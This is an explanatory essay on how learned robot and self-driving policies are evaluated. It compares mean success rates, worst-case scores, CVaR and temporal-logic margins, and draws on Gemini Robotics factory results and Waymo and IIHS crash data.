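# Worst-case evaluation of learned robot policies and the idea of a licence test

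## How robot policies are scored, and what an average leaves out

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers wrote that program by hand, often as a list of positions for an arm to reach. A learned policy is trained on data instead. In behaviour cloning, one common method, a person steers the robot through a task many times, often by remote control. A training process then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar camera images. Learned policies now fold shirts, sort car parts and help drive cars on public roads.

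Robot policies are usually scored by an average, such as the share of attempts in which a robot arm succeeds or the number of crashes a self-driving car has per million miles. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether an average is enough for a machine that can crush a hand or hit a pedestrian. One alternative resembles the driving test for people, in which an examiner fails a candidate for running a red light even if they park well.

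### What testers count

Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a "vision-language-action" model, which converts images and instructions into motor control. The behaviour of such a model comes from the combined effect of a very large number of numerical weights, and nothing in it corresponds to a line of code reading "stop if a hand comes near". An engineer cannot tell from the weights what the robot will do in a situation it has not met.

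Mathematical proof helps only in simple cases. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that formal methods usually strictly limit how complex the policy and the model of its surroundings can be. They also consider human intuition a poor guide to which new settings will make a policy perform badly. People therefore test policies by running the robot.

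A rollout is one attempt at a task, from a starting condition to an end. The success rate is the share of rollouts that achieve the task. A scenario is a type of situation, such as a car cutting in or a hand entering a robot's workspace. A test case is a scenario with its numbers fixed, such as a car cutting in 15 metres ahead and travelling 10 km/h slower. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For a robotaxi, that means certain streets, speeds and weather, and for a factory arm, perhaps one work cell, a list of parts and a range of lighting.

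Small changes in those conditions can greatly affect a policy's success rate. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that folds T-shirts with two arms. From four starting arrangements of the shirt, it succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran the same policy from the same four arrangements and got no successes in eight rollouts. At a steady success rate of 65%, eight failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 4,400 tries. On two of the arrangements, the policy had succeeded in all ten rollouts before the reorganisation, but it failed all four afterwards. The researchers suspected a shift in the surroundings, which they could detect only because they had matched the starting arrangements.

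Even "success" needs a definition. Three members of one team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hover over the table with the empty cup, put the cup down and knock it over. Two scored the attempt as a failure and the third as a success.

### Ninety-six per cent in a car factory

Today's headline results are averages of this kind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) presents the model as Google DeepMind's most capable for controlling robots. The model's best-known result comes from a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers, succeeding 96% of the time (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

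This is a strong result because the brackets and production lines were real, and learned policies often get worse when they leave the laboratory. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance dropped very little in the move to the Mercedes line, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch.

If future work resembles the trial, a plant manager can use the figure to expect about 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts and compare the cost of fixing them with the cost of the labour saved. If each attempt also fails independently of the others, the robot has a 1.7% chance of completing 100 in a row without an error. The engineer Andrew O'Shei argues in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics* (2026) that production managers want far more from a station: thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error. Even a 50%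 chance of 1,000 such cycles in a row would require a success rate of about 99.93%.

The manager still wouldn't know whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers. If it refers to single brackets, a container that needs ten of them would come out right only 66% of the time. If it refers to containers of ten, each pick succeeds about 99.6% of the time, which makes the robot much better. The manager would also need to know the number of attempts, since 24 successes in 25 and 960 in 1,000 both come to 96%. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the cycle time of the line. Above all, the manager would want to know what happened in the other 4%. Missing a bracket and picking it up again adds a few seconds, but a bracket put in the wrong container may end up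 on the wrong car.

Other robotics groups do the same. In 2024 Vincent and colleagues observed that researchers commonly evaluated policies on fewer than 50 rollouts and recorded only the success rate or average reward. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that year that papers often gave a percentage with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success, and with hardly any statistical analysis. They asked researchers to write down the success criteria in advance, report counts for each condition, keep the evaluator from knowing which policy is running, and describe the failures.

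DeepMind's 2026 release partly meets these requests. The company published separate success rates for individual laboratory tasks, which are more informative than a single overall number, but it left out the count for the factory result, which a buyer would care about most. One company's announcement is weak evidence about a whole field, and research papers may well do better than product launches. Still, the most prominent robot result of the autumn falls short of what researchers requested two years earlier.

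### Two policies and five scenarios

Suppose a factory must choose between two policies, A and B, and tests each equally often in five scenarios. (The numbers are invented.) Policy A succeeds in 100% of attempts in four scenarios and 75% in the fifth. Policy B succeeds in 94% of attempts in every scenario. A has the higher mean, 95% against 94%, but its worst case, the lowest success rate over these five scenarios, is 75%, against 94% for B.

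A's mean is 95% only if the fifth scenario makes up a fifth of all attempts, because the mean weights each scenario's success rate by how often that scenario occurs. If the fifth scenario's share of attempts is *w*, A's mean is 100 − 25*w* per cent, while B's stays at 94% whatever the mix.

| Share of attempts in the fifth scenario | Mean of policy A | Mean of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.98% | 94% |
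| 5% | 98.75% | 94% |
| 20% | 95% | 94% |
| 24% | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 94% |

Only the mix of work changes from row to row, and the ranking of the two policies flips at 24%. A supplier who reports a mean has therefore chosen a mix, knowingly or not, and a buyer whose work has a different mix should expect a different mean.

A worst-case score does not depend on how common each scenario is, but it does depend on which scenarios are included. Without the fifth scenario, A's worst case would be 100%. If that scenario were instead split into four equally common test cases, its 75% might turn out to be the average of three cases in which A always succeeds and one in which it always fails, making the worst case zero. A worst-case score therefore means little unless its author specifies the scenarios or test cases used.

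Which policy the factory should buy depends on what the fifth scenario is. If it arises once in 1,000 attempts, then over a million attempts A fails 250 times, always in the fifth scenario, while B fails 60,000 times, 60 of them in the fifth scenario. If the scenario is an unusually shiny bracket, A is much better. If it is a worker's hand in the robot's path, A strikes or traps a hand 250 times and B does so 60 times, and almost all of B's other failures are dropped parts. A sensible manager would then refuse both policies, but A's mean success rate of 99.98% would not show why.

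### Scenario, chance and severity

An average merges at least three kinds of difference between rollouts, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some of the variation in success rates is between scenarios. In the laboratory tests that 智东西 reported, Gemini Robotics 2.5 served pastry with tongs in 100% of attempts, closed a toolbox lid in 93%, untied a bow in 70%, swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% and folded trousers in 40%. Success rates can also differ between closely related tasks. For the earlier Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. The same model picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time.

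Differences just as large can occur within one task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, with five rollouts per policy from each. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, so all the failures came from the other two, where the success rates work out to 30% and 50%. If the team had tested one policy mostly on easy arrangements and the other mostly on hard ones, they might have wrongly concluded that one was much better. Evaluators can address this kind of variation by reporting each scenario separately.

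A policy may succeed and then fail in the same test case by chance, because it makes random choices or because its surroundings never repeat exactly. In another of the team's experiments, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray from ten starting positions, twice from each. One succeeded in 14 of 20 rollouts (70%) and the other in 13 (65%). The first policy failed twice at each of three positions and never failed anywhere else, which looks like a fixed weakness. The second failed twice at each of two positions and once at each of three more, where the outcome seems to have been partly luck, although two attempts per position are too few to be sure.

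The distinction matters because a second try helps against bad luck. Suppose two robots each have a success rate of 75%. If one drops any bracket one time in four, independently on each try, it will fail twice in a row only about 6% of the time. If the other can never grip one type of bracket in four, it gains nothing from trying again. A second try may also be impossible in some scenarios, such as when a person's hand is in the way. Repeating each test case more times would distinguish the two robots.

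A success rate also leaves out how severe the failures are. Each trial is scored only as a success or a failure, so a harmless pause and a broken wrist count the same. The same mistake can have worse consequences in one setting than in another. In O'Shei's example, a robot that misses a corner while folding cloth loses a second, but one that drops a bracket stops the station and the line behind it.

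The pancake experiment of Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows that a policy with a higher success rate can also have more collisions. One policy flipped and served a pancake in 11 of 17 rollouts and collided with something in two of them. Another served it in only 4 of 23 but never collided with anything, though so few rollouts are weak evidence of a difference in safety. In the energy-bar experiment, the researchers did not count collisions with other objects as failures. That is a reasonable choice for a study of grasping, and they stated it openly, but a reader who saw only "70%" would not know that a rollout could count as a success after the arm had knocked something over. To capture severity, the evaluator has to record what went wrong and decide how bad it was.

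Successful rollouts also vary in quality. When the team had a robot arm push a bowl across a table, one success took 4 seconds and another took 15, with the arm waving above the bowl for most of that time. On a production line with a fixed cycle time, the slower one could count as a failure.

### Five positions

Researchers, companies and regulators have proposed five broad answers to these problems.

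1. Defenders of averages hold that the overall rate of harm in realistic use is what matters to the people exposed to it, and that a well-measured average is the best guide to that rate.
2. Advocates of tail-risk metrics would judge a policy by its worst small share of outcomes, for example by conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 5%.
3. Those who favour a deliberate search for failures want testers and algorithms to hunt for the test cases that break a policy, since a random sample may never contain them.
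4. Proponents of a licence test would draw up a fixed set of required manoeuvres, such as stopping for a hand, and keep the system out of operation until it passes every one, so that success in one scenario cannot make up for failure in another.
5. Supporters of a safety case doubt that any fixed test is enough and ask the developer for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, together with monitoring once it is in service.

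## The case for judging by average failure rates

A pedestrian cannot know what situation a robotaxi will be in when their paths cross, so what matters to them is the total risk from all situations together. Expected harm measures that total. For each scenario, an evaluator multiplies how often it occurs (*f*), the probability that the system fails in it (*p*) and the severity of a failure (*s*), then adds up the products:

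*H* = Σ *f* × *p* × *s*

If *f* is the number of occurrences per million miles and *s* is the number of injuries per failure, *H* is the expected number of injuries per million miles, and the system with the lowest *H* injures the fewest people. A success rate alone cannot give this number because it ignores severity.

A worst-case rule can pick the more harmful of two systems. Suppose a city must choose between robotaxis C and D, with these invented records:

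| Scenario | Times per million miles | Injuries per failure | C fails | D fails | Injuries per million miles, C | Injuries per million miles, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Another car runs a red light | 100 | 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Child runs out from behind a van | 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | | 0.90 | 3.05 |

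C's lowest success rate is 80% and D's is 95%, so judging only by the worst scenario favours D. Over 100 million miles, though, C injures 90 people and D injures 305. C injures 15 more children but 230 fewer other people, and the worst-case rule gives those 230 no weight. The city could still prefer D, but only by treating one child's injury as worse than about 15 of the other injuries. A defender of averages can accept that, since a car does more damage to a child on foot than to a belted driver, but would put the extra weight in the severity column, where people can see the number and argue about it.

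The same reasoning applies to deciding when to put a system on the road. The robotaxi company Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that compared deploying cars that crash only slightly less than people do with waiting years for much better ones. According to Waymo, deploying earlier prevented more harm in the study's model. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, wants robotaxis "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported.

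Evaluators can estimate *H* for a fleet already in service without listing the scenarios. The fleet encounters situations as often as they occur on the road, and crash reports record how badly people were hurt. Injury crashes per million miles, sorted by severity, are therefore a fair estimate of expected harm on the streets where the fleet drives.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers in the same places, counting every crash regardless of fault.

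| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,024, and in 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where it predicts 58. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

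The improvement varies widely by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%, and rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

Deaths carry the most weight in any severity-weighted sum, but they are also the outcome with the least data. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small. In a study of four of the same cities, described below, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in roughly six over the whole distance Waymo has driven.

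### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would give a lower rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

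The company then makes the human crash data as comparable to its own as the data allow. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and takes human crashes from the counties where it operates. Because crash rates also vary within a county, it weights each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. If the fleet drives mostly in dense city centres, the benchmark therefore rises towards the human crash rate in those centres.

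NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of the headline 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those reductions are just as large or larger.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers still has several mismatches. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although people crash more late at night. The national estimate of unreported crashes may be wrong for a particular city. The human data also include old cars, drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million of its miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92%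 lower than for the whole driving population and 90% lower than for recent models. It deliberately keeps drunk and distracted drivers in the comparison because it wants to know what happens to injuries when its cars replace the driving that people actually do. Driving as well as a sober, attentive person is a harder standard, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Waymo also revised its method in late 2024, when it began including injuries of unknown severity in its own count and added the small-area weighting to the human figures (Waymo 2025, release notes).

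### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) left the human figures as the police recorded them and filtered the robotaxi crashes instead. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a person was driving and events that were not crashes, such as a scrape on a driveway, which left 736. They read the account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

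Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The judgement about reporting is subjective, but the researchers kept the "maybe" cases in, which raises Waymo's rate. According to the federal records, police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes" and 16% of those they marked "no", so the labels correlate with actual police involvement.

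| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million. The overall human rate of 4.06 comes from a mix of cities with far more driving in Los Angeles than Waymo's. Reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix gives about 3.8, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that, so the mix explains almost none of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

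Human benchmarks for the same city can differ widely. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The insurers' region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the insurers' figure, even though Waymo's count includes injuries that the insurers would have judged too slight to report. Waymo's cars therefore clearly have a lower injury rate than human drivers in San Francisco, though how much lower is quite uncertain.

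Both analyses take Waymo's mileage from the company, which publishes it voluntarily. If its cars had no real advantage, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to produce the insurers' result, which seems very unlikely. The larger problem is that other operators publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes worth reporting for Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

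### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the insurers' count, 31 were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes across all US operators. Among the more serious crashes of driverless cars, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang looked only at occupied cars, the driverless share rose to 44%. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, speed and time of day.

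Jang's comparison covers what happens once a crash has occurred, so it leaves out the drop in the number of crashes. Waymo adds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Judging by expected harm also lets the company count some of the benefit, since a crash that hurts nobody adds no injuries to the total.

A fairer complaint is that the published rate counts miles driven without passengers, which take no one anywhere. If half of all miles were empty (the true share is not public), the number of injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be double the published rate, and the reduction would be 64%. Extra traffic could also reduce the benefit, but at Waymo's current rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

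### Old software, new cities

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, but there is little sign so far that good results from old versions are hiding a worse new one. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's data through December 2025, 82% in March 2026 according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and 82% in June. Subtracting the December totals from the June ones isolates roughly the newest 100 million miles, although Atlanta joined the comparison in between. The benchmark predicts about 361 injury crashes for those miles, and Waymo had 297 fewer, also a reduction of about 82%.

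A cumulative crash rate is still slow to show that a new release is worse. Suppose a release doubled the injury crash rate and drove five million miles, about ten days' driving for the fleet in 2026. It would have about seven injury crashes instead of three or four, and the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Those ten days alone wouldn't be conclusive either, because a fleet whose crash rate hadn't changed would have seven or more about 6% of the time. Waymo says it doesn't split its results by release because differences are harder to detect in smaller portions of data. It relies on separate checks before each release to decide whether new software is ready.

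Another problem is that, as Teoh and colleagues warn, their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, but in July 2026 it was preparing to run without drivers in Denver, which does. It also plans to operate in London and Munich, and has begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

The five cities give some evidence that Waymo's average failure rate carries over between similar places. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction, which ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, therefore depends more on the human crash rate in each city than on Waymo's. For forecasting injuries in a sixth warm American city, Waymo's own rate is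 a better starting point than the 82% reduction.

A fleet's crash rate in one city is not enough to forecast its crash rate in Denver in January. In principle, the formula can be adapted to a new city by keeping each *p* and *s* and substituting that city's *f*. But a fleet's crash rate is a single total, and nobody can recover the separate failure probabilities from it. If the fleet has never encountered a scenario, such as driving on packed snow, there is no *p* to carry over. A forecast for Denver therefore requires testing each scenario separately.

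### Danger without a crash

If a car passes a stopped school bus when no child happens to be crossing, the crash count doesn't change. Naomi Yarin and Preet Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for its passengers without the car hitting anything.

Waymo's benchmark comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle, even if someone says the vehicle helped cause them. For example, if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits the crash. Waymo reasonably argues that police data don't list untouched human-driven cars either, so including them on one side only would be unfair. But people are still hurt in these crashes, and a full account of expected harm would have to include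 those injuries.

Defenders of averages can reasonably reply that dangerous acts eventually show up in the injury count. If an illegal turn causes an injury once in every 100 attempts and the fleet makes it 10,000 times, the record will show about 100 injuries. This reply weakens as the act gets rarer. If passing a school bus injures a child once in 10,000 times and the fleet has done it 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance that the record shows no injuries, even though the expected number of injured children is 0.1. To include that expected harm, an evaluator has to count the illegal passes and estimate how often one would injure a child.

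## The case for measuring the worst part of the distribution

Expected harm averages rare severe losses with common trivial ones, so a policy can have a lower average than another and still cause worse accidents. Suppose a tester runs two policies, A and B, 100 times each and gives every rollout a loss, a number that rises with the damage. A has a loss of 1 in every rollout. B has a loss of 0 in 98 rollouts and 40 in the other two, so its average is lower, at 0.8.

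| Measure of loss | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 5% | 1 | 16 |
| Maximum | 1 | 40 |

To define these measures, let *Z* be the loss in a rollout and *s* the share of worst outcomes that interests the tester, here 5%. (In the formula for expected harm, *s* meant severity.) The value at risk is the level of loss that the policy exceeds in no more than that share of rollouts:

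VaR(*s*) = the smallest *z* for which P(*Z* > *z*) ≤ *s*

B loses more than 0 in only 2% of rollouts, so its value at risk is 0. That number marks where the tail begins and would stay the same if the two bad rollouts had cost 40 million. CVaR averages over the whole tail instead:

CVaR(*s*) = (1/*s*) × ∫₀ˢ VaR(*u*) d*u*

For 100 rollouts and a share of 5%, CVaR is the average of the five worst losses. For B, it is (40 + 40 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 16. A share of 100% gives the mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the maximum. The maximum depends on a single rollout, and it never falls as the tester runs more.

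### The imaginary certification agency

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask which of these measures a sensible regulator could use. They doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They also reject the maximum, because a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive.

To find something in between, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs a robot may cause. A risk measure is the agency's rule for turning a distribution of costs into a deposit. Economists call such a rule coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

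- **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- **Translation invariance:** a certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

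Majumdar and Pavone add two more requirements. Insuring robots jointly must bring no discount if their costs always rise and fall together, and robots with the same distribution of costs must require the same deposit.

Some popular measures violate at least one of the six axioms. Value at risk violates subadditivity. If two robots each have an independent 4% chance of costing $40, the 5% value at risk is zero for either one alone but $40 for the pair, since the chance that at least one goes wrong is 7.8%. The mean plus the variance violates monotonicity. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more, yet it gets a worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its lowest-cost outcome increases the variance. CVaR satisfies all six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee,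 which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

However, the mean and the maximum also satisfy all six axioms. The axioms are a good reason to prefer CVaR to value at risk, but no reason to prefer it to the mean.

A defender of averages can point out that over a million rollouts B loses 800,000 and A loses a million. If 40 understates how bad B's accidents are, the severity weight should again be raised. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs to get cautious behaviour can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot act irrationally. The warning is fair for costs that engineers tune until they like the result, but it applies less to severity weights that a regulator publishes and defends.

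A better argument for CVaR is that the probabilities are uncertain. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the highest mean loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was in the tests. Raising the probability of B's bad outcome from 2% to 40% gives a mean loss of 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is its CVaR. Someone who cares only about averages can therefore still use CVaR, as the average loss they would face if the situations the robot handles badly were 20 times as common in service as in the tests.

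### Why pass/fail results are not enough

Tail metrics add almost nothing when the tester records only success or failure. Give each failure a loss of 1 and each success a loss of 0, and let *p* be the probability of failure. If *p* is at least *s*, the worst share consists entirely of failures and their average is 1. If *p* is smaller, the worst share contains all the failures and some successes, and the average is *p*/*s*. So:

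CVaR(*s*) = min(1, *p*/*s*)

This number either ranks two policies in the same order as the mean or ties them. The factory's two policies, each tested equally often in five scenarios, failed in 5% and 6% of attempts. Over the worst 5% of attempts, they tie at 1. Over the worst 10%, they score 0.5 and 0.6, in the same order as their means.

Graded losses do not always help. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove that CVaR is still a fixed multiple of the mean whenever imperfect outcomes are rarer than the chosen share. This is true of B, whose CVaR is 0.8/0.05 = 16. A policy that lost 21 in four rollouts out of 100 would have a CVaR of 16.8 and rank below B, although its worst loss would be about half as large as B's.

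Far fewer than 5% of robotaxi trips injure anyone, so the average number of injuries over the worst 5% of trips (the CVaR) is 20 times the average over all trips. A regulator who already has the injury rate would learn nothing from it. A useful tail metric needs a quantity that varies between ordinary rollouts, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian or the peak force of a robot arm's contact with its surroundings.

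### Scoring the margin

Many safety requirements are limits, and a tester can turn a limit into a graded score by recording how far the robot stayed inside it or went beyond it. A pass/fail check on a 200-newton limit treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, as Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeVLA-Bench*, one of several benchmarks that now apply such limits to robot arms.

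Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing these rules about quantities that change over time. Each rule yields a margin, which is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. The calculation starts from a simple comparison. If an arm must stay at least 20 cm from a hand, the margin at any moment is the distance minus 20 cm. A few operations then build up the full rule:

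- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period. If the arm's closest approach is 24 cm, the margin is +4 cm, and if it is 13 cm, the margin is −7 cm.
- "At some point" takes the largest. If the arm must slow to below 0.25 metres per second within half a second, and its lowest speed in that time is 0.15, the margin is +0.10.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

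The tester can turn the final margin into a loss by reversing its sign, then calculate the CVaR of that loss. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications (2022)* defined risk this way and showed how to estimate it from recorded runs.

The margin can distinguish between rollouts that get the same success label. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that calculates margins while a policy runs in a simulator. In one task, a robot arm had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One rollout succeeded by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although the pudding ended up slightly inside the basket both times. In a third rollout, the robot put a juice carton in the basket instead and failed by 448.5 mm. The two failures count equally in a success rate.

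A margin doesn't measure harm, because an arm that comes 7 cm too close while moving slowly is less dangerous than one that does so at full speed. Centimetres and newtons also can't be compared directly, so joining two rules with "and" requires a common scale. Fan and colleagues create one by choosing a level for each rule at which a violation counts as fully severe. Choosing these levels takes as much judgement as choosing the severity weights in an average.

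### When the mean and the tail disagree

*Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), describes a simulated test in which one policy does better on average and the other does better in the worst runs. Two neural networks each steered a car through the same left turn 1,000 times, with random starting positions and noise in the controls. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep a system within safe limits. The car had to stay within a set distance of the planned path. The loss was the negative of the margin by which it met this rule, so a positive loss means the car left its lane.

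| Measure | Imitation | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed in lane | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Mean loss | −0.248 | −0.375 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 0.462 | 1.125 |
| CVaR, worst 15% | 1.436 | 1.818 |

The barrier controller scored better than the imitation controller on average but worse in the tail. This is good evidence that the mean of a graded score can mislead. It is weaker evidence that tail metrics are better than success rates, because the imitation controller also stayed in lane in a larger share of runs.

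The margins showed differences that the success rate could not. After the first ten seconds, the barrier controller had better margins in the worst cases, which suggests that its trouble was recovering from a bad starting position. On another rule, about steering back towards the path, both controllers had the same pass rate, but the barrier controller had larger margins.

Every loss in the table is an upper confidence bound, which the researchers raised to allow for chance. That is why the imitation controller has a positive value at risk, even though it left the lane in only 2.5% of runs. Even with 1,000 runs, the allowance was large enough to move the figure from inside the lane to outside it.

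### From a few rollouts to the whole distribution

Vincent and colleagues wanted a guarantee for graded scores that covers good, middling and bad performance at once, because a policy with a good average may still perform unacceptably in its worst cases.

1. Before testing, the evaluator fixes the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions. The rollouts must be independent, and conditions must not drift between them. Stopping after a lucky streak would break this requirement, and so would testing while the sun sets.
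2. The evaluator runs the policy and scores each rollout.
3. For every possible score *x*, the evaluator calculates the share of rollouts that scored *x* or worse. Plotted against *x*, these shares form a rising staircase, the empirical distribution.
4. The evaluator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and raises the whole staircase by an offset ε. The size of ε depends only on the confidence level and the number of rollouts, whatever the true distribution looks like.
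5. With 95% confidence, the true distribution lies on or below the raised staircase at every score. The evaluator can then read off a pessimistic value for the mean, any quantile or the CVaR.

A simple formula gives a slightly cautious offset for *n* rollouts and an error probability α:

ε = √(−ln α / 2*n*)

For 50 rollouts at 95% confidence, the offset ε is about 0.17. If 3 of the 50 rollouts (6%) scored below some level, the true share below it could be as high as 23%. Vincent and colleagues calculate the offset exactly, which makes it slightly smaller, mainly when there are few rollouts.

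The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks after changing colours in the scene. For each task, they ran 1,000 rollouts to establish the true distribution and 4,000 more to build 100 separate bounds from 40 rollouts each. The bounds should have held 95% of the time and actually held 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. Unadjusted estimates from 40 rollouts were too optimistic about half the time. The colour changes had unpredictable effects. One policy performed much worse after a can and the floor were repainted, while turning a cube blue made little difference to another.

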